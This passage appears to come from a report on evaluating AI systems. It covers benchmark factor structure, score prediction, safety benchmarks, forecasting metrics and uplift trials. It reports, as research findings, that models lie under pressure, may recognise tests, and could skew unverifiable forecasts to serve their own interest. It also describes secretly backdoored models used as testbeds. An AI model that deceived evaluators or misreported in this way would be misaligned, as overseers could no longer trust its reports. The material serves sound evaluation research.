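Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked at smaller tables with no missing scores, in which two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. This is weaker evidence than the hidden scores because the tables were so small. The table with the most benchmarks (13) had only six models, and five factors can perfectly describe the variation among any six models.

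Earlier studies also found few factors, though they disagreed on how many. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 models in 2023. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that one factor explained 85% of the variation across 591 models and 12 benchmarks.

The common factor needn't be a single ability inside the models, because developers who spend more on computing power, data and training tend to improve many skills at once. A model with twice the budget of another will probably do better at both chess puzzles and French grammar, even if the two skills have little in common.

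How strong the factor looks also depends on which models are in the table. This table includes both GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone, and almost any test would separate those two. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across all 84 models, they would correlate at about 0.57 among ten leading models whose scores are only a third as spread out. This effect, called range restriction, also makes hiring tests look weaker among people who already have the job. The lower figure is the relevant one for a buyer choosing among ten leading models.

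### Predicting a new model's scores from a few known ones

Zeng and Papailiopoulos use this pattern to fill the gaps in the table. Their method, BenchPress, first rescales each percentage score $s$ to $\log\frac{s}{100-s}$, which stretches differences near 0 and 100. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. BenchPress then takes the overall average, adjusts it for how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is, and adds a correction based on two factors.

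Zeng and Papailiopoulos simulated the release of new models using 27 existing ones, each with more than 20 known scores. For each model, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed 1, 5 or 10 of the model's scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one revealed score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

Part of this fall comes from counting each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Suppose a model has 30 known scores and BenchPress is given 10 of them. Ten of the 30 errors are then zero, so the median lies between the fifth and sixth smallest errors on the 20 scores it had to predict. Three quarters of those 20 predictions have errors larger than the reported median.

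The table estimates how much this matters for a model with 30 known scores, assuming that prediction errors follow a bell curve around zero. The third column shows what the reported figure would be if extra scores didn't improve the predictions.

| Scores revealed | Reported median error | Reported error if extra scores didn't help | Estimated median error of real predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
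| 5 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

By this estimate, ten known scores reduce the error by slightly less than half, compared with nearly three quarters according to the reported figures. The correction is smaller for models with more known scores. With 40 known scores, the last figure in the table would be about 4.0.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a test that measured error only on hidden scores. They gave BenchPress at least half of each model's known scores and all the scores of other models, and its median error was 4.6 points. Guessing the average score on each benchmark would have been off by about 10 points, so BenchPress is useful even if the figure of 2.6 understates its error.

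They also looked for the five benchmarks that best predict a model's other scores. The best set includes GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and gives a median error of 3.9 points. This figure also includes the known scores, which count as zero error. They point out that they chose the five benchmarks using the same scores they then predicted, so the error for new models may be larger.

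When choosing between models, order matters more than exact scores. BenchPress puts 84% of pairs of models in the right order on a given benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores are at least five points apart. The gaps between leading models are often smaller than that.

Predictions are more accurate when the benchmark and the model each have many known scores, the benchmark closely resembles another, and the model resembles an earlier one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate the risk of error from factors like these and from how much different prediction methods disagree. Among the 20% of predictions they trust most, the median error is 1.8 points. A firm could accept those predictions and run the other benchmarks itself.

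However, researchers can check BenchPress's predictions only against published scores. Developers may prefer to publish scores that make their models look good, so BenchPress may be less accurate for unpublished scores, which are the ones a user would want to predict.

A language model can also predict benchmark scores. Given the scores of five similar models and no names, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress. When it was also given the names of the models and benchmarks, the error fell to 3.5 points. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had learned which models are good at what, or because it had memorized some of the published scores. It could not have memorized the scores of a model released after its training.

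### Predictions fail for models stronger than the calibration set

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests 11 methods that estimate a model's score on a benchmark from its answers to only 50 of the questions. The tests cover 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. The simplest method takes 50 random questions and reports the share the model gets right. Most of the others also use results from models that have answered every question.

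In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues fitted the methods to a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In another, they fitted the methods to the weakest half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table shows the average error in points.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct on 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
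| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Random questions with a correction for prediction error | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For stronger models, the method that was best for similar models had nearly three times the error of simply using the share of questions answered correctly. More questions didn't fix this. With 200 questions, the method's error was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the simple share.

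A regression can greatly underestimate a model that is much stronger than those used to fit it. Suppose the models used for fitting score 40% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A score from 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the differences between models on those questions are noise. The best regression therefore counts each point above 40% as only about a third of a point. For a model similar to those used for fitting, this reduces the typical error from 7 points to 4. But if a new model's true score is 80%, the regression predicts about 54%.

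The support firm should apply the same correction to its top agent's test score, which probably reflects some luck. The correction works if the new agent comes from the same population as the old ones. If it is a much better kind of agent, its high score mostly reflects ability rather than luck, and the correction lowers it too much.

The last method in the table uses earlier models' results on each question as predictions, in place of a judge's grades. It is a form of prediction-powered inference, so bad predictions don't distort its estimates much. For stronger models, it beat the simple share on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its average error was only about 13% lower.

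Stronger models are the most important case because new models are often better than old ones, and people run benchmarks largely to find out how much better. If a model closely resembles earlier ones, its users can already guess roughly what it can do. The formula in the example underestimates the new model by 26 points. If the benchmark tested skills needed to build a weapon, an underestimate like this might lead evaluators to conclude that a dangerous model was safe.

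The main test of PACE provides little evidence about this case. Song and colleagues set aside one of 14 models at a time and calibrate on the other 13, which usually include both stronger and weaker models. On each agent benchmark, only the best model is stronger than every model in its calibration set. Eleven of the 14 models also share a developer with at least one other, as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 do. A harder test would set aside the best five models together, or all models from one developer.

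However, the experiment by Zhang and colleagues may be a harder test than predicting most real releases. They fitted on the weakest half of the models and predicted the top 30%, leaving out those in between, so every model they predicted was well above those used for fitting. A new model is often only slightly better than the last one. Their result is probably a good guide to sudden jumps in capability, but too pessimistic about small steps.

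The test of BenchPress on 27 new models is closer to real use, because BenchPress predicts each model's scores without data from later models. The new models came out during roughly the year in which reasoning models became common, so many were probably stronger than most of their predecessors. After the adjustment for revealed scores, the median error with five or ten known scores is about 4 to 6 points, and there is no sign of the collapse that Zhang and colleagues found. The two results don't contradict each other, because BenchPress uses scores on whole benchmarks, which are less noisy than scores on 50 questions.

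Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of the newest third of their models from either the oldest third or the middle third. Predictions from the middle third were more accurate, which supports the advice to keep the calibration set up to date.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos already had the scores for the 27 models when they ran their test, and they chose the number of factors and other settings using a table that included those models, so even this test isn't a real forecast. It would be more convincing to publish predictions for models that don't exist yet and compare them with the scores after release.

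Until someone does this, a sensible way to check a model that looks unusually strong is to run it on a random sample of the expensive tasks. Fifty tasks from SWE-bench Verified cost about $60 at the prices above. The estimated score will be off by several points, but the error won't be larger just because the model is better than its predecessors.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

The common factor also makes trustworthiness harder to measure. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability, its scores will rise as models become more capable, even if they don't become more trustworthy.

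In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks correlate with general capability across models. They calculated each model's capability score from the common factor in a set of capability benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high, including around 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests whether they can predict people's moral judgements.

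Other safety benchmarks had weak or negative correlations with capability. More capable models scored as less safe on a test of hazardous knowledge, which a safe model is supposed to lack. The title refers to the danger that developers will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. The models in the study are now old, so the exact correlations may have changed, but the same analysis can be run on any new benchmark.

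Capability does make models safer in some ways. A model with more medical knowledge will give fewer patients harmful advice by mistake. This is a good reason to care about the score, but a benchmark that closely tracks capability adds little for someone who already knows how capable the model is. It also doesn't show how the model will behave when it can give the right answer but has an incentive not to.

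A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.8 with capability, which then accounts for 64% of the variation between agents. Say half of the remaining variation comes from trustworthiness, which is unrelated to capability, and half from noise. The safety score correlates with trustworthiness at only 0.42. But if the support firm subtracts the score that each agent's capability would predict from its actual safety score, the difference correlates with trustworthiness at 0.71. The firm should therefore look for agents that do better on the safety benchmark than equally capable agents do.

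This works only if the part of the score that capability doesn't explain really reflects trustworthiness. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove this, because a benchmark that produced random numbers would also be uncorrelated with it. The firm should also check that an agent gets a similar score when retested with different questions.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

An ordinary quiz doesn't separate honesty from capability, because it marks a lie and a mistake the same way. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Richard Ren, Arunim Agarwal and colleagues, separates them by using two kinds of prompt. The first prompts are neutral and establish what the model believes about a question. Later prompts give it a reason to say something else, such as a request to write publicity for a company with something to hide. The model counts as lying if its statement contradicts its earlier answers,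 whether or not those answers were true.

For example, suppose a support agent tells a customer that refunds are available for 30 days when the limit is 60. If the agent believes the limit is 30 days, it is honest but inaccurate. If it knows the limit is 60 days but says 30 because it has been told to reduce refunds, it is dishonest. The dishonest agent would get full marks on a refund policy quiz given without any pressure.

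Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Many leading models that did well on tests of truthfulness often lied under pressure. This is good evidence that accuracy is a poor proxy for honesty, at least among models from early 2025 or earlier.

The test assumes that a model's neutral answers reveal what it believes, but the model could answer neutral questions falsely too. When a user asks a model to play a role, it isn't always clear whether a false statement is a lie or part of the role. A high honesty score also shows only how the model behaves in these tests, which it may recognize as tests.

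### How often authors justify what they measure

Such confusions would be easier to avoid if benchmark developers explained why their scores measure what they claim to measure. *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, found that only about half of the articles did so. A benchmark without this explanation may still be good, but its users have to work out for themselves what a score means.

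Authors sometimes try to fill this gap by showing that their benchmark correlates with established ones. This is weak evidence because of the common factor. If 131 of 133 benchmarks correlate positively with general capability, a new test of legal reasoning will probably correlate with existing legal tests even if it has little to do with law. Its authors should also show that it correlates more strongly with other legal tests than with math or coding tests. BBQ, the social bias benchmark, failed this kind of comparison.

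## Scoring judgement before the answer is known

The support firm must wait six months to learn which agent keeps the most customers. Suppose a government asks ten AI systems how likely it is that a commercial fusion power station will be running at the end of 2040. The government needs to decide now which system to believe, but it won't know the answer for about 14 years. It also has no calibration set, because no current AI system was making forecasts 14 years ago.

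### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$(q - y)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

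$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. A forecaster therefore does best by stating the probability she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*, and benchmarks of AI forecasters, such as the one in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), commonly use the Brier score.

The term $p(1-p)$ depends on the event, not the forecaster. Someone who knows only that an event has a 5% chance will score 0.0475 on average, which looks excellent next to 0.25. As *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns, a low score alone doesn't show how much a forecaster knows about the individual questions.

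For the fusion question, $y$ is unknown until 2040, so an evaluator has to use something else.

### Logical consistency

Without knowing any outcomes, an evaluator can check whether forecasts contradict each other. Suppose a system gives a 40% chance that a fusion station will be running and a 70% chance that, if one is, electricity will be cheaper than today. The chance of both must then be 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. If the system gives 40% when asked separately about both, at least one of its three forecasts is wrong.

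A gambler who could bet against the system at these odds would be certain to make money:

- She sells it a ticket for $0.40 that pays $1 if there is a station and electricity is cheaper.
- She buys 0.7 of a ticket that pays $1 if there is a station, for $0.28.
- She buys a ticket for $0.70 that pays $1 if electricity is cheaper, with a refund if there is no station.

With no station, she keeps $0.40 − $0.28 = $0.12. With a station, she receives another $0.70 from her partial ticket, which pays for the third ticket. If electricity is also cheaper, the $1 she wins covers the $1 she owes. She makes $0.12 in every case.

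*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the guaranteed profit of this kind that a gambler could make in a simulated market whose prices move as the gambler trades. A second, "frequentist" measure is the number of standard deviations between a set of forecasts and a consistent set. A system fails a check if its forecasts are at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to the event not happening.

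They applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some questions came from forecasting platforms, and a language model wrote the others from news articles. All the questions had known answers by the time of the study, so the team could also compute Brier scores. The table shows how closely inconsistency, measured by guaranteed profit, correlates with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column follows from the rules.

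| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Platform questions | News questions | Does "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Double conditional | The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the possible range | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Rewording doesn't change P(A) | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
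| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the possible range | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

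The conditional checks look like good proxies for accuracy, but the evidence is limited. With about a dozen forecasters, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The correlation also depends on the measure used. On platform questions, the correlation for expected evidence is 0.20 with guaranteed profit and 0.77 with the frequentist measure.

Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, much as a common factor underlies scores on different benchmarks. Paleka and colleagues found that errors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, correlate with the Brier score at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. The combined consistency score correlates only slightly more strongly when inconsistency is measured by guaranteed profit, but clearly more strongly with the frequentist measure, at 0.85 on platform questions and 0.66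 on news questions.

### A consistent forecaster that knows nothing

A forecaster that gives 50% to every event and to its opposite passes the negation check perfectly without knowing anything about the events. It passes seven of the ten checks in all. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. On news questions, the three checks it fails have the highest correlations in the table. This may be luck, but a plausible reason is that a forecaster can't pass those three by giving the same cautious number to everything.

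A forecaster that knows nothing can pass all ten consistency checks. It can treat every basic question as an independent coin flip, giving 50% to each event, 25% to any two both happening and 75% to at least one of two. These forecasts are perfectly consistent, but their Brier score on the basic questions is still 0.25. A forecaster that is certain of a false but coherent story about the world is also perfectly consistent, and its Brier score can be as bad as 1.

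A contradiction therefore proves that something is wrong, but consistency is only weak evidence that forecasts are accurate. In 2024 the checks could still distinguish between forecasters because even good models often failed them. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions. If developers remove the contradictions without also making the forecasts more accurate, the checks will no longer provide this information.

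### Whether more consistency brings more accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent. For each question, their program asked the model logically related questions, calculated how a gambler would exploit contradictions between the answers, and used that calculation to correct the original forecast. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks that the program used, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

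Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several corrections on a newer system, GPT-5.1 with web search. For each of 1,587 questions, they generated related ones, such as questions about the opposite event or a stricter version of the same event. The table shows the change in the Brier score on the original questions and in the gap between 1 and the summed probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives.

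| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to reconcile the forecasts using their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest set of consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction did worse than simple averaging, even though averaging left more than half of the inconsistency in place. One of the two made the forecasts less accurate.

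Moving a group of related forecasts to the nearest consistent numbers can never worsen their average Brier score, because the actual outcomes are always consistent with each other. This guarantee is weak, since the correction can still worsen the forecast that matters. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent pair is 45% and 45%. If the candidate loses, the total Brier score for the two forecasts improves from 0.410 to 0.405, but the score on the first worsens from 0.16 to about 0.20.

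The trained model did better largely because it could read the system's reasoning for each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. A contradiction seems most useful as a sign that one forecast is based on evidence the system overlooked in another. The training also rewarded accuracy on questions with known outcomes, so the result doesn't show that consistency alone would have helped.

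Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, did the reverse. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 50,000 forecasting questions with known answers, without rewarding consistency. Its forecasts became much more accurate. On questions that run to 2028, its inconsistency fell by 15% on the guaranteed-profit measure and by 4% on the frequentist one. (The main text gives 44% and 19%, but the paper's table of individual checks supports the smaller figures.) Contradictions between an event and its opposite worsened by 46% and 37% on the same two measures. Someone tracking only the consistency scores would have missed most of the improvement in accuracy.

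### Closeness to a crowd estimate

The average of many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical individual forecast. In 2017, Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed *proper proxy scoring rules*, which use a crowd's estimate $c$ in place of the unknown outcome. The Brier score for a forecast $q$ is then $(q-c)^2$.

If she expects the crowd's estimate to be $m$ on average, her expected score is

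$$(q-m)^2 + \text{Var}(c),$$

so her best answer is $m$, whatever she believes about the event. The rule rewards honesty if $m$ equals her own belief. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), this may work if all forecasters report truthfully and consider the combined estimate better than their own. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't guarantee honesty in theory.

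The rule rewards conformity when a forecaster knows something the crowd doesn't. Suppose one of the government's ten systems has found an obscure engineering report and puts the chance of a fusion station at 60%, but expects the crowd to say 20%. It can expect a penalty of about 0.16 for stating its belief and almost none for copying the crowd. If AI forecasters become better than people, scoring them by their closeness to a human crowd will penalize them on the questions where their forecasts are better.

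The evaluator mainly needs to know whether the crowd is biased, because the proxy score reflects accuracy if the crowd's estimate is unbiased, as *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains. Witkowski and colleagues recommend *extremizing* the average, which means moving it further from 50%. Ten forecasters who each have a different reason to say 70% would probably say more than 70% if they pooled their reasons. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (2018) shows how to correct the scores if the evaluator has a noisy stand-in for the outcome and knows its biases, but nobody knows how biased today's crowd is about 2040.

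An AI system can also match a crowd by looking up the crowd's forecast. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that ForecastBench, a popular benchmark, scores unresolved questions against human crowd forecasts, so a system that finds the current prediction market price gets a nearly perfect score on them. They suggest giving AI systems the market price and measuring how much the systems improve on it. This would remove the benefit of copying, but it only works once the outcomes are known.

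### Predicting the other team's forecast

With *reciprocal scoring*, organizers divide forecasters with good track records into two separate teams and pay each forecaster for predicting the median forecast of the other team. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that a forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, because the truth is what the two teams are most likely to agree on.

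However, teams could agree on an answer that takes less work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all guess zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. Each is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to change her answer. If everyone knows that one of the three will always do the serious work, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, only the equilibrium at 500 million remains.

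Private information remains a problem. A forecaster who has read an untranslated article should ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Large teams that share information reduce this risk. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. These chances are not independent for ten copies of one AI model, because copies tend to find and miss the same things.

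Karger and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and new COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. A second group competed under reciprocal scoring, which rewarded forecasts close to those of a panel of proven forecasters. The control group received prizes at random. Median accuracy, in standard deviations (lower is more accurate), was −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring was slightly but significantly worse than accuracy prizes (−0.51 compared with −0.61).

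This is good evidence that people try hard when they have to predict what experts will say. It is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2040, because the questions resolved within four weeks and concerned quantities with plenty of public data, so the panel was unlikely to share a large bias. If experts are wrong about fusion in the same direction, both teams will predict the same wrong number and be rewarded for it.

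### Short-range questions as a guide to long-range skill

An evaluator can score forecasts about next month within weeks and then trust the most accurate forecasters about 2040, but this assumes that the same skills matter at both ranges. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive", but argues that better forecasts would be extremely valuable even if accuracy improved only for forecasts one to five years ahead.

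In 2024, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. This gives some reason to trust a source's long-range forecasts if its short-range forecasts on the same topic have been accurate, but much less reason to trust its forecasts about fusion because it is good at predicting elections.

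The longest comparisons for AI systems still cover short periods. Chandak and colleagues tested models on 302 questions that resolved between May and August 2025. Accuracy fell gradually from month to month, but their trained model had the best Brier score in all four months. Every system received news articles from up to a month before each question resolved, so this was hardly a test of long-range foresight.

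A short-range ranking can also put a lucky gambler above an honest forecaster. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election that could go either way. An honest forecaster gives 50% to each and scores 0.25, where lower is better. Ten others each pick a winner at random and treat it as certain, so each scores either 0 or 1. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them scores 0 and tops the ranking. Paleka, Goel and colleagues say it is unclear whether current AI forecasters gamble like this, but ranking many overconfident systems would have the same effect without deliberate gambling. They recommend testing over several separate periods.

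The Brier score adds another distortion by giving little weight to rare events, which often matter most in the long run. In an example from the same paper, half of the questions are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster wins, even though a government worried about pandemics would want the first.

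A record of short-range forecasts is much better evidence of capability than of trustworthiness. A system with an interest in more fusion funding could forecast honestly when someone will soon check the answer, but exaggerate fusion's chances for 2040.

### Testbeds

A *testbed* is a question whose answer the evaluator knows but the tested method cannot use. The usual testbed for forecasters is a *backtest*, in which the evaluator gives a system only information from before some past date and asks about events that have happened since. Unlike a live forecast, a backtest gives a Brier score immediately.

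The difficulty is keeping the answer out. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe several ways in which it gets in:

- **The choice of questions.** Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A system that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the evaluator already has an answer. In one data set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this kind of reason.
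- **The search engine.** A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only later.
- **The model's memory.** Developers publish the date at which a model's knowledge ends, but a model may know about some later events.

Newer studies deal with these leaks to different degrees. Chandak and colleagues avoided search engines and used fixed monthly copies of news sites. Even so, over 40% of the training questions that a language model selected for them contained the answer, although its instructions forbade this. Training on such questions made the forecaster worse. Yuan and colleagues used only questions that appeared after their models' training, but relied on a search service's date filters. Any leak through those filters would probably improve the original and corrected forecasts alike, so it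 would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods.

Testbeds are also useful for trustworthiness, where the evaluator often can't observe the target at all. A developer can secretly train a model to misbehave after a certain phrase and ask an independent team to find the problem. The developer knows the answer, so the exercise shows whether the team's tools work, but only for faults like the planted one. If every planted trigger is a short phrase, a tool that searches for short phrases will do very well but may still miss misbehaviour that arose naturally.

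A good testbed for the fusion question would need a gap of 14 years between forecast and answer. An evaluator could train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it about 2004. The model would have far less to learn from than current systems, so its accuracy would be weak evidence of theirs. But with several such models, the evaluator could check whether the most consistent ones, or the ones with the best record for 1990, were also the most accurate about 2004.

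## Experiments that compare test scores with results in use

Researchers will have to wait years to check AI systems' predictions about 2040, but for many other questions they can measure both a proxy and something close to the target within months and see whether the two agree. Several teams have done this recently, mostly in randomized trials, which decide by chance who may use an AI system. In most of these studies, the test measured a model working alone, while the result in use also depended on a person, a place or a standard that the test left out.

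Many of the trials measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means differences between versions of a model instead.

### Medical advice for the public

In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios from a written set of ten. Participants had to say what might be wrong and where the patient should seek care. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used any source they liked. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%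 of cases.

*Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), since updated to cover the trial, reports that people using a model were no better than the control group at choosing where to seek care and worse at identifying relevant conditions.

A model tested alone reads the whole scenario, but a person using the model has to decide what to tell it, and may leave out the symptom that matters or overlook the right suggestion in its reply. Bean and colleagues found both problems, and report that neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted them. The participants were acting out scenarios and weren't ill, so the trial itself only approximates what happens when sick people ask for advice.

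Hua and colleagues looked at how such conversations begin. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and reveal danger signs later, and ran each case on three models. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. An instruction to ask questions first reduced this to 0 of 12. Even then, only one of the three models immediately asked a vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication, a question that would have revealed that the patient took insulin.

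A scripted patient makes this problem hard to see, because the script supplies the decisive facts whether or not the model asks for them. So for two of the cases, Hua and colleagues added a simulated patient who answered only what the model asked. Their experiment is small, with one run of each case per model and condition, and it doesn't measure how often real patients are harmed. The support firm's one-hour test could have the same weakness if its old tickets contain details that a human agent had to ask the customer for.

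Simulated patients can still find faults cheaply. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a set of them, based on real conversations, for testing medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. It reports that real conversations are longer and more varied, so the simulations reduce the failures that reach users but don't eliminate them. The correct answers were also sometimes in dispute. When a chatbot in Kenya sent a patient to a clinician in a case that called for emergency care, the evaluators scored this as one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss.

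The evidence is mixed on whether doctors get more out of a model than the public does. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, access to a language model didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians who assess skin conditions became more accurate with a model's help, but also relied on it when it was wrong. A model's own score doesn't show how often doctors will notice its mistakes.

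### Novices in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on computer-based tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. This raised the concern that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models with such scores help novices succeed at laboratory work.

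The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks of work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The main outcome was completion of three central tasks, called the "core sequence".

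| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Core sequence, forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Core sequence, measured | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Cell culture task, measured | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |

Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and the experts expected AI to more than double the completion rate, but slightly fewer people completed the core sequence with AI than without it.

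But only nine people completed the sequence, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, so the result is weak evidence that AI gave no help.

To get a more precise estimate, the team pooled all five tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing how few people finished. It suggests that AI makes success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further on average, and their completion rate was higher than the internet group's at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Together, these results make a modest benefit seem more likely than none.

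Studies of written work differ widely in how much uplift they find. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists public studies of uplift on harmful tasks. Among those that report a ratio, it ranges from 0.94 to 2.5. The highest comes from a test in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons with Claude Opus 4, which was also available in the laboratory trial.

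The laboratory estimate of 1.4 is lower, but its interval includes 2.5. The ratios also measure different things. Raising a plan's score from 20 to 50 out of 100 is an uplift of 2.5, even though both versions might fail in a laboratory. The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that written tests overstate practical help.

The trial is more informative about very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect a safety study might need to detect. Both of the trial's intervals exclude an improvement that large for these participants and models.

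Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask and may not recognize a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models badly. Although the models could interpret images, 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. However, people who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

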